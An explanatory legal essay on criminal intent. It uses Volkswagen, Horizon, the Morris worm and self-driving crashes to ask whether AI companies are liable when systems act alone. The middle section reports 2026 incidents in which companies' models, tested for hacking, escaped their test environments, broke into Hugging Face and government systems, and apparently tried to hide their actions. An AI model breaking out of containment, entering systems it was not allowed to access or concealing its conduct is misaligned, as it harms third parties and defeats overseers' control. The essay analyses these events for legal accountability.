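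The maker of the dosing program could therefore face a misdemeanour charge even if she did not know about the fault, provided the fault made the program "adulterated" or "misbranded" under the Act. But if the program worked as labelled for adults, and the hospital alone chose to use it on a child, she may have committed no offence.

### England and continental Europe

English courts once convicted people of recklessness for failing to notice an obvious risk. The House of Lords ended this in *R v G* on 16 October 2003. Two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to some newspapers behind a shop and left them burning, expecting the flames to go out. The fire spread to the building and did about £1 million of damage. According to the summary in the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, there is now a "requirement to prove awareness of risk", and the defendant's age and characteristics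 are relevant. Taking the risk must also have been unreasonable in the circumstances known to the defendant. Unlike the Model Penal Code, the English test does not require a gross deviation from normal conduct.

Many civil-law countries, whose law descends from Roman law and continental codes, further divide what Americans call recklessness. In Germany, a person who sees that a harm is possible and accepts it acts with *dolus eventualis*, the lowest form of intent. A person who sees the possibility but seriously trusts that the harm won't happen is only consciously negligent. Under German law, the dosing maker intended the injury if she thought "a child may get hurt, and so be it", but not if she thought "the nurses will surely notice". The distinction is hard to apply because courts have to infer a person's attitude from their behaviour.

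Germany also punishes negligent bodily injury, with up to three years in prison. The maker who never thought of children could therefore be prosecuted there, but would probably go free under the Model Penal Code.

### Volkswagen: a crime presented as a bug

In May 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests of three diesel cars. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen spent the next year blaming technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of 18 September 2015. In December 2014 the company announced a recall of about 500,000 cars for a software fix, but Californian regulators found that the fix made little difference. The regulators then withheld approval for the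 2016 models until they had a proper explanation. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat on the laboratory tests.

The software was strong evidence of intent because a programmer could hardly write code to detect an emissions test by mistake, even if they could mistakenly disable the emissions controls on the road. The software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to work out whether the car was being tested, and it ran the full emissions controls only during a test.

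According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement of January 2017, supervisors realised in 2006 that they could not build a diesel engine that both met the new American emissions limits and would attract customers. In 2012, engineers investigating hardware failures suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. This was a genuine bug in the cheating software, and they dealt with it by making the software better at recognising a test. Employees then told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars. In August 2015, after a company lawyer hinted that an order to preserve documents was coming, about 40 employees at Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi destroyed thousands of documents.

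Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. Its criminal penalty was $2.8 billion. James Liang, an engineer, was sentenced to 40 months in prison, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager, to seven years. The deception was purposeful. The engineers knew about the pollution but would have preferred to avoid it.

The case of Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, was harder. In 2023 he told a Munich court that he had not known of the manipulation, but admitted that he had recognised it as possible and accepted it. That admission closely matches the textbook definition of *dolus eventualis*, and the court convicted him of fraud and gave him a suspended sentence of 21 months. It would have been much less useful to an American prosecutor, who must prove an intent to defraud.

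### Horizon: bugs prosecuted as crimes

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu and its subsidiary ICL built for the British Post Office. From 1999 the Post Office installed it in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When the system recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted them. The Post Office itself secured about 700 convictions between 1999 and 2015, and other prosecutors brought the total to more than 900.

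Some of the shortfalls that Horizon showed were not real. In 2015 a subpostmaster recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. The screen did not clear, so the subpostmaster kept pressing "enter", and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Horizon now showed £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu later found that the same fault had affected 88 branches over five years.

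Theft requires dishonesty and an intention to deprive the owner permanently, and a shortfall alone can't establish either. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, faced a charge of stealing about £36,000, although the Post Office's own investigator had reported that he could find no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting in exchange for the Post Office dropping the theft charge. Like many others, she had signed false accounts that didn't match the cash in her branch, but she did so to cover a gap she couldn't explain, and Horizon was the main evidence that any money was missing.

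The law of evidence made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was reliable unless evidence showed otherwise. Subpostmasters could seldom get that evidence, because Fujitsu held the error logs.

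The Post Office and Fujitsu knew of at least some faults. In autumn 2010 their staff discussed a bug that had hit about 60 branches, and the meeting note recorded a possible impact on court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's figures. That autumn a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing £74,000, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. She was pregnant at the time. Her lawyers did not have the note. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of.

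The logs came out in a civil action by 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters. On 16 December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. On 23 April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including those of Hamilton and Misra. It held that the Post Office had treated a shortfall on an unreliable system as a proven loss and had in effect made defendants prove their innocence. Morissette's trial judge had made a similar mistake by presuming a guilty mind from the act alone. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

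In 2020 the Metropolitan Police opened an investigation into possible perjury and perverting the course of justice in the Horizon prosecutions. Both offences depend on what particular people at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about the bugs when they assured the courts that the system worked.

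## Were the 2026 break-ins by AI companies' own models crimes?

The break-ins were probably not crimes under the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), at least on the facts disclosed so far. Nearly every CFAA offence that could fit requires someone to have entered a computer intentionally and without permission, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at the companies wanted their models to do that. Some of the companies may have been reckless, but under the CFAA recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows a deliberate break-in, not for the break-in itself.

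### From Hugging Face to government websites

In early July 2026, OpenAI began testing how well several of its models could hack, and it lowered their safeguards against hacking for the tests. The test environment's only connection to the internet was one restricted link. The models got out on 9 July and reached Hugging Face's live systems two days later. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, gives these dates. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and described about 17,000 separate actions with little or no human direction. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were its own models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

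Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Associated Press) that the models were looking for information they needed for a task. The event therefore closely resembles the case of the agent that breaks into a server because that is the quickest way to finish an errand.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the records of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that its models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. It blamed a "misconfiguration" that had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the company had told the models they had no connection. By 24 August, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had also announced containment failures, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026).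 Meta also blamed a misconfiguration, which had let one of its models hack another company. Google made a similar disclosure in September.

Later that month it emerged that OpenAI's models had also reached government systems, including an Australian health website. The news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the Education Department's website.

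The companies said the break-ins arose from testing and evaluation. These cases are simpler than most AI incidents because each company had built the models, run them and set their tasks itself, so there is no careless or malicious customer to share the blame.

Tucker writes that the companies portrayed the hacks as "inadvertent" results of testing. The hacks were very likely inadvertent in the sense of "unintended". It is much less clear whether they were inadvertent in the stricter sense that no responsible person knew of a serious risk, and the answer may differ between companies.

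### The CFAA's three grades of damage

Section 1030(a)(5) of the CFAA deals with damage to computers. It has three grades:

| Provision | What the defendant must do deliberately | Fault required about the damage | Longest usual prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmit a program, code or command | Intent to cause it | Ten years |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Recklessness | Five years |
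| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None | One year |

The longer terms apply only if the offence causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Otherwise the maximum is one year for all three.

Suppose a man breaks into a hospital's server to look around, and the server crashes. If he wanted the crash and sent the command that caused it, he falls under (A). If he realised that looking around might crash the server and carried on, he falls under (B). If he was careful and didn't expect the crash, he is still guilty under (C), provided the crash caused a loss as well as damage. But a technician who mistypes an address, enters the hospital's server instead of her own and crashes it has committed none of these offences. Although she was careless and did harm, she never intended to enter a computer that was off limits to her.

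Provision (C) therefore requires intentional access but no fault for the damage, so it isn't strict liability. AI companies resemble the technician more than the intruder, unless a prosecutor can show that someone at the company meant the models to get into Hugging Face or a similar system.

The CFAA defines "damage" as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, so an intruder who only reads or copies files may not have caused any. Prosecutors would then turn to section 1030(a)(2), which covers obtaining information from a computer and does not require damage. A separate offence covers accessing non-public federal government computers. Both offences again require intentional access without authorisation.

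The Justice Department reads this requirement strictly. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, notes that the department's policy tells prosecutors to be ready to show that the accused knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized. OpenAI certainly knew that it had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have known during the test that its models were entering them.

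### The worm that got away from its author

The best-known case about a program that did more harm than its author wanted is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, on the early internet. He wanted to show how weak network security was and meant the worm to be unobtrusive. He had limited how often it would copy itself onto the same machine, but he misjudged the numbers, and it multiplied far faster than he expected. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research institutes became very slow or crashed. Morris and a friend then sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they reached most people too late.

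The CFAA then had one damage offence, which covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused losses of $1,000 or more. Morris argued on appeal that "intentionally" applied to the losses as well as the access, and that he had never intended any losses. The appeals court concluded that only the access had to be intentional, because an earlier version of the law had repeated the mental element for the second half of the offence and Congress had dropped the repetition in 1986. The court upheld his conviction. Morris's sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

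Cohen and colleagues read *Morris* as support for a case against AI companies, because the worm went on to do damage "without further direction from its creator". The decision does answer one defence that a company might try, since a person who releases a program can't escape liability by pointing out that he did not choose each computer it entered, or that it was more effective than he had planned.

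The Morris case is much less help on the question of access. Morris wrote his program to enter computers on which he had no account, and it did so, though more often than he intended. OpenAI set up a test environment that was supposed to contain its models. If Morris had been studying his worm on an isolated machine and it had escaped through a connection he thought was safe, the government would have had to prove that he intended the access, and it would probably have lost.

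Congress had roughly such cases in mind when it amended the law in 1986. The 1984 version punished people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation. Congress changed the word to "intentionally" because senators worried that the old wording might catch people who got into someone else's files by accident. The court in *Morris* discussed this change at some length.

### A plausible theory of recklessness

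Cohen and colleagues make the most developed argument for prosecution, in an alert written on 3 August, before Google's disclosure and the news about government websites. They suggest a prosecutor could rely on (a)(5)(B), the recklessness provision. OpenAI had taken a very capable model, deliberately lowered its safeguards, told it to exploit software vulnerabilities and left it with some connection to the outside world. In their view, that could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk.

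This is quite a persuasive account of recklessness. OpenAI ran the test because it thought the models might be good at hacking, so it can hardly say that the possibility never occurred to it. It also knew about the link to the outside, because it had put it there. The company's best answer is that the risk was justified, or seemed well controlled. Somebody has to find out how dangerous these models are before the public gets them, and a test with all the safeguards switched on would reveal little. OpenAI had also restricted the link, which suggests that it thought about escape and believed it had dealt with the danger. A jury would want to know whether any engineer had warned that the restriction was weak.

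Anthropic's case is different. If its account is accurate, its staff believed the test environments had no internet connection. They may have been negligent in not checking, but they would not have consciously disregarded a risk they thought they had eliminated. The same may be true of Meta. A record showing that someone had reported the open connection and been ignored would weaken that conclusion for either company.

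But even clear recklessness would not be enough to support the charge. Under (a)(5)(B), a defendant must *intentionally* access a computer and *recklessly* cause damage to it. The theory in *AI Gone Rogue* shows at most that OpenAI was reckless about whether its models would access someone else's computer, but the statute requires that access to be intentional.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even without intending it. He stopped short of saying that the models were tigers without locks. Most people would agree with him about the owner, but his example also shows the gap. If the tiger gets into a neighbour's kitchen and mauls somebody, the owner might well be guilty of a crime of recklessness, but not of breaking into the kitchen, and most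 crimes under the CFAA are crimes of breaking in.

Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which owners sued the carmaker over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged their cars. A federal court in Georgia found that the owners had adequately alleged the intent that the CFAA requires. But Porsche had chosen to send the update to those cars, so, like Morris, it intended the access and was mistaken about the consequences. The case was also a civil suit at an early stage, when a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true.

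The programmer who blogs as mortoray (2026) argues in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?* that the companies did intend to hack, just not these particular victims. He points out that someone who tries to hack one system and ends up in another still has the necessary intent. He adds that the break-ins were a foreseeable result of deliberate design choices, which he thinks establishes criminal intent.

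He is right that a hacker can't excuse himself by saying that he hit the wrong target. However, that rule transfers a guilty intention from one victim to another, and OpenAI's intended targets were its own test systems, which it was entitled to attack. If a shooter at a rifle range aims at a paper target and the bullet goes over the wall and hits a passer-by, he may have been reckless or negligent, but his intention to hit the target doesn't become an intention to hit a person. He also confuses foreseeability with intent. Foreseeability can be evidence of negligence or recklessness, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted the harm.

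Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies were trying to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson he would not be looking at a CFAA charge "as the statute exists today". Bailey helped write the department's policies on when to use the Act. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) likewise describes the law as assuming that a human intended the break-in.

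By contrast, Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime chief in the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the department does have statutes for a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If the damage to other companies were substantial, he said, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. He may be thinking of a stronger case than the known ones, such as a company that kept testing after someone had shown it that its models were getting out.

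Private lawsuits are more promising than prosecution, though the CFAA is an awkward basis for them too. Section 1030(g) lets people sue only for damage or loss suffered "by reason of a violation", so a victim must prove intentional access just as a prosecutor must. It also bars suits over negligent software design. Hugging Face or another victim would have an easier time with an ordinary negligence claim under state law. In California, a defendant can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

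Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to lower a safeguard, including who approved it and which containment measures they relied on. The record can show that the company thought the risk was small or well worth taking. It can also prove that the company knew about the risk, which is usually the hardest part of recklessness for prosecutors to establish.

### If employees had done it

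On 30 September Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee to take any of the long reports on what happened at OpenAI and replace the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, had already said that a human who did what the models did would have committed a felony.

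Ohm's test works well for the *actus reus*. Somebody or something entered Hugging Face's computers without permission and tried to take data. The agents also tried to hide what they had done, according to 葉's (2026) account of the hearing in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. When human employees hide what they have done, as Volkswagen's did by destroying documents, jurors take it as strong evidence that they knew it was wrong.

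But swapping the words also adds the missing element of the crime, which is intent. An employee can form an intention, and American courts often attribute it to her employer. Current doctrine offers little guidance on whether they could do the same with a model. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarized in its headline one federal appeals court's view that an AI agent can't violate the hacking law, but the person using it might.

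Ohm did not claim that OpenAI was guilty. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that, at the same hearing, he said the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws in some cases. He argued that conduct that would plainly be criminal if a person did it currently falls outside the law when software does it. He urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable and recommended using consumer protection law and state tort law in the meantime. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he wanted strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths tied to AI cyber incidents.

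### Does repetition turn surprise into knowledge?

OpenAI called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks only the first company can use that defence, and only once, because it could say it hadn't known what its models might do. After a second, third or fourth break-in, he told Johnson, companies "can't say that anymore", and a company whose models broke in again would be acting at least knowingly.

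The argument is attractive because it concerns only what people at the companies had learned and needs no theory about the minds of machines. However, it depends on when they learned it, and the order in which the companies disclosed the break-ins is a poor guide to that. Anthropic announced its three cases after OpenAI's announcement, but it had found them in the records of tests it had already run, and it may have had no more warning than OpenAI when it ran them.

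OpenAI's access to government websites would be a better test of Kajunju's argument. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, dates the Australian breach to around September, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. If that date is right, OpenAI had known since July that its models could leave a test environment and break into outside systems. If the models instead reached the site in early July and the breach only became public in September, it happened before OpenAI had its first warning.

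Even with the dates established, "knowing" may be too strong, because it requires practical certainty. Suppose one hacking test in every 500 ends with a model in somebody else's system. Whoever starts a particular test can be fairly confident that nothing will go wrong, but a company that runs 5,000 such tests a year without changing anything can be more than 99.99 percent sure of at least one break-in. That probably doesn't count as knowledge, any more than a carmaker's general foresight of road deaths does. The case would be stronger if one particular type of test kept failing in the same way.

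Recklessness would be much easier to prove if a break-in happened again. After July 2026, no frontier AI company could plausibly claim not to know that its models might escape their test environments. A company that kept testing in the same way, with similar containment, would be consciously taking that risk. But a company that had rebuilt its test environments and still suffered a break-in would have a good defence, because it would have responded to the warning.

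Under the CFAA, though, neither recklessness nor knowledge about the access is clearly enough, because Congress deliberately replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally". Kajunju acknowledged that applying the Act to these hacks could be complicated. The argument would fit some state laws better. California's computer crime statute, for example, covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses or "causes to be accessed" a computer. That wording might cover a company that ran a test knowing it would end in a break-in.

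Foreign law offers prosecutors little more. Under England's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a defendant must intend to secure access and know that the access is unauthorised. Recklessness about impairing a computer is enough, much as it is under the CFAA, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised. EU countries must criminalise intentional access to information systems "without right". In Australia, whose health website OpenAI's models reached, the basic offence of unauthorised access also requires that the defendant intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised.

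### Priorities in Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a month before the first break-in. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Its examples include "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the order helped create criminal and civil exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". That seems exaggerated, because a president can tell prosecutors which crimes to pursue first but can't change what they must prove, and the order covers only access that is already illegal. Its verbs, "utilizes" and "employing", also suggest a person who deliberately uses AI to break in. Baker McKenzie describes the target as bad actors who use agents for nefarious purposes,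 which fits a criminal gang far better than a laboratory whose test went wrong.

Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, seemed to take a similarly narrow view when Senator Josh Hawley questioned him in September. Patel said that the bureau needed to use its resources against people who create models that go rogue "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", and that it couldn't punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal then altered. Neither example covers the break-ins, in which nobody had a criminal purpose and no outside criminal was involved. Taken literally, his standard is also narrower than the CFAA, since it wouldn't have covered Morris if his only purpose had been to expose weak security. Attorney General Todd Blanche left more room for prosecution, saying that the department would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates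 criminal law".

According to Tucker, the FBI had announced no investigation as of 24 September, and Mills reported on 13 October that nobody had filed criminal charges. The only official scrutiny made public by then was a congressional investigation led by Hawley and an inquiry by California's Attorney General. Neither of these means that anyone has found evidence of a crime. Federal investigators often say nothing before charging someone, so their silence is only weak evidence that they aren't investigating.

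### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill is separate from the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on the day of OpenAI's disclosure.

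Press reports differed on how much fault the bill would require of developers. Roll Call wrote that AI firms would be liable for "reckless design". The itemised summary by 葉 gives a lower threshold, under which a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it had failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew *or should have known* that its agent was capable of hacking. 葉's account is more reliable because it summarised the bill's provisions after the senators had announced the bill, whereas Roll Call was describing a plan that Hawley had outlined on 29 September. If 葉's summary is right, negligence would be enough for liability.

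Recklessness seems to be the standard for operators, the people or companies that put an agent to work. 葉 describes them as liable if they know that their agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. Taken literally, this would make the agent the reckless party, but criminal law has no way of judging whether an agent is reckless, so the bill more probably covers operators who are reckless themselves. Roll Call also describes the plan for users as liability for reckless deployment. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both groups, including for attempts and conspiracies. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

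Prosecutors could easily show that a company like OpenAI "knew or should have known" that its agents could hack. Every leading developer measures how well its models can hack, and OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face during such a measurement. The main question at trial would therefore be whether the company's safeguards had been reasonable. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that anyone intended the access, which they would struggle to do today.

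This would be a large step for federal criminal law. In *Elonis* the Supreme Court refused to read a negligence standard into a statute that did not contain one. Congress can write one in, but it has rarely done so for serious crimes, and the bill as summarised omits the *Model Penal Code*'s requirement of a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. A single configuration error by an engineer could expose a company to prosecution if a jury thought that a reasonable developer would have caught it. Hawley defended the idea by arguing that an agent is a product and that people who make one in a "reckless kind of way" should be responsible for the damage. Recklessness is a higher standard of fault than the one his bill apparently sets for developers.

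Bailey doubts that rewriting the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to treat all technologies alike. A special rule for AI agents would create odd results. A company whose AI agent did damage could be guilty through carelessness, while a company whose self-copying but unintelligent program escaped from a laboratory and did the same damage would still be liable only if it had intended the access. The senators could reply that ordinary programs seldom find a way into a stranger's computer on their own.

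Reporters also disagreed about whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, and Mills later wrote the same, but LaCasse reported only that they had announced plans to. It had not become law by mid-October, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the newly elected Congress convenes in January 2027. Even if it passed, its criminal penalties could not apply to the 2026 break-ins, because the US Constitution forbids punishing anyone under a criminal law made after the act.

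## Whose state of mind counts when the system acted by itself?

Under present law, only a human's state of mind can make an AI-caused harm a serious crime. Courts cannot try a machine, and they can usually convict a company only because of what someone who worked for it meant, knew or ignored. When a system has acted by itself, prosecutors therefore look for a person close enough to the event to blame, and the clearest examples so far are drivers.

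### The nearest human

Rafaela Vasquez was the backup driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a dark street with her bicycle in Tempe on 18 March 2018. According to Newsday (2023), the car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her or determined that she was moving into its path. Uber had switched off the automatic emergency braking and relied on Vasquez to step in. The authorities said she was watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone.

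Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, which is a more culpable state of mind than negligence, but it doesn't require anyone to die. The plea fits the facts reasonably well, because a professional safety driver who looks away from the road can hardly be unaware of the danger.

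The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, named the driver's failure to watch the road as the main cause. It also criticised Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers, and found that switching off the emergency braking had increased the risk. Uber nevertheless faced no charges. In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office did not explain why.

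Vasquez's lawyer told the court that, because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash "was not a question of if but when". That would have been strong evidence of recklessness if a manager at Uber had written it before the crash, but the defence said it five years later, so it is at most evidence that the company should have seen the danger.

Kevin Aziz Riad was an ordinary motorist, not a tester. On 29 December 2019 his Tesla, running on the Autopilot driver-assistance system, left a freeway at 74 miles per hour, ran a red light in Gardena, California, and killed two people in another car. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash in a partially automated car. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, which could have sent him to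 prison for more than seven years. He got two years' probation, with conditions including 90 days of house arrest, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*.

Fortune (2023) reported in December that Aziz Riad, a driver convicted of not paying attention, would pay $23,000 in restitution. The same article mentioned that Tesla was recalling more than two million vehicles to fix a defective system that was supposed to make sure drivers paid attention while using Autopilot. The defect doesn't excuse Riad, but it makes him look less like the only one at fault.

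The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system takes the blame for its failures, even when the operator had little control over them, and this protects the technology and its maker. Her main examples predate self-driving cars and include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, see the same pattern in the Uber case.

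Whether the objection helps Vasquez depends on what an attentive driver could have done. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an *Arizona State Law Journal* article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anybody to respond instantly when such a system fails. But 5.6 seconds is quite a long time, and the safety board thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. However, people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them, and Uber's safety plan relied on one person doing that. Elish's argument is therefore a better reason to investigate the company properly than to acquit the driver.

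Drivers also end up in court for the practical reason that a camera can record their inattention, but not what managers understood about their company's braking system. Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down.

### How a company gets a state of mind

In the invented case of the dosing program, the owner made every decision, so her state of mind was also her firm's. Suppose the firm now has 400 employees. A support engineer reads the pharmacists' emails, realises that a child could be badly hurt, and closes the complaint because she doesn't want to delay a big sale.

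American courts would attribute her recklessness to the firm, however junior she is. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of her job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English law is narrower, though Parliament has recently widened it. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) states that the offender must be a senior manager who was using the powers that came with the job. An English prosecutor would probably need to show that someone more senior than the engineer had also understood the emails.

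Both doctrines attribute a person's guilty mind to a company, so they require a guilty person. Suppose one employee knew about the high doses, another knew that children's wards used the program, and the two never spoke. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees had known. Judges have been more reluctant to combine employees' states of mind into an intention, and even the combined knowledge includes only what humans knew.

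England makes an exception for deaths. Under a law in force since 2008, a company commits corporate manslaughter if a gross failure in how it organises its activities kills someone to whom it owed a duty of care, and its senior management played a substantial part in that failure. The prosecutor doesn't have to find one guilty individual. The offence doesn't cover the dosing case because the girl survived.

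Now suppose an AI agent answers the firm's support email. It reads the pharmacists' warnings and closes both complaints, and no employee sees them. The firm has received a warning in the ordinary sense, but an AI is neither an employee nor a senior manager, so neither doctrine applies. A prosecutor could still ask who let an agent handle safety complaints, and whether that person did it to avoid hearing about them. If that person was saving money and never thought about safety, the firm was at most negligent.

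The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would fill this gap by treating the AI much like an employee. He argues that courts should attribute an AI's conduct to the firm that controls it and profits from it. Slabe calls this solution elegant but sees two difficulties. Courts would have to infer the firm's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which may be hard to prove. And because *respondeat superior* only attributes acts to a firm, the quality of the firm's safeguards would not affect its guilt.

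Slabe would create a new offence instead, based on a British law that punishes large organisations for failing to prevent fraud. A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct had caused harm above some threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence would cover events like the 2026 break-ins. The company would be guilty unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. Unlike the British offence, which requires a human fraudster with the necessary intent, Slabe's would not require any individual to be guilty.

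Slabe concedes that this is "in substance" a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed, and many criminal lawyers would object to both features. The Horizon prosecutions show the danger of making defendants, in effect, prove their innocence. Slabe answers that the burden should fall on whoever has the evidence. The distinction is fair, since the subpostmasters couldn't get access to Horizon's error logs, whereas an AI company owns its logs.

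### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, then a student there, with murder, and his trial is due to start in June 2027, according to WTXL, a local television station. A year after the shooting Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Ikner appeared, from chat logs, to have asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest.

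Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier argued that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) bases this on Florida law, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it.

Uthmeier's thought experiment is like Paul Ohm's, which replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", but it works less well because answering a question about ammunition, unlike breaking into a computer, is not wrongful on its face. Florida's courts also require that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen. A gun-shop assistant who explains which cartridge fits which pistol is not a murderer unless he wants the customer to kill someone. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that anybody could have found online and did not encourage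 the crime. A human who had read the whole conversation might have guessed what Ikner was planning, but to call that person a murderer, Uthmeier must also assume that they intended the crime.

Uthmeier's investigators are looking for individual people who may be responsible. They demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats by users and on reporting crimes to the police, and its organisational charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting. Uthmeier acknowledged that he was not certain OpenAI was criminally liable. He said he wanted to know "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

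What people knew and what they should have done are very different questions. "Should have done" describes negligence, which is far from enough for aiding a murder. Uthmeier also spoke of individuals who knew that this type of event might take place. Almost everybody at an AI company knows that some user might one day ask for help with a shooting, but that is as weak a basis for a charge as a carmaker's general knowledge that people will die on the roads.

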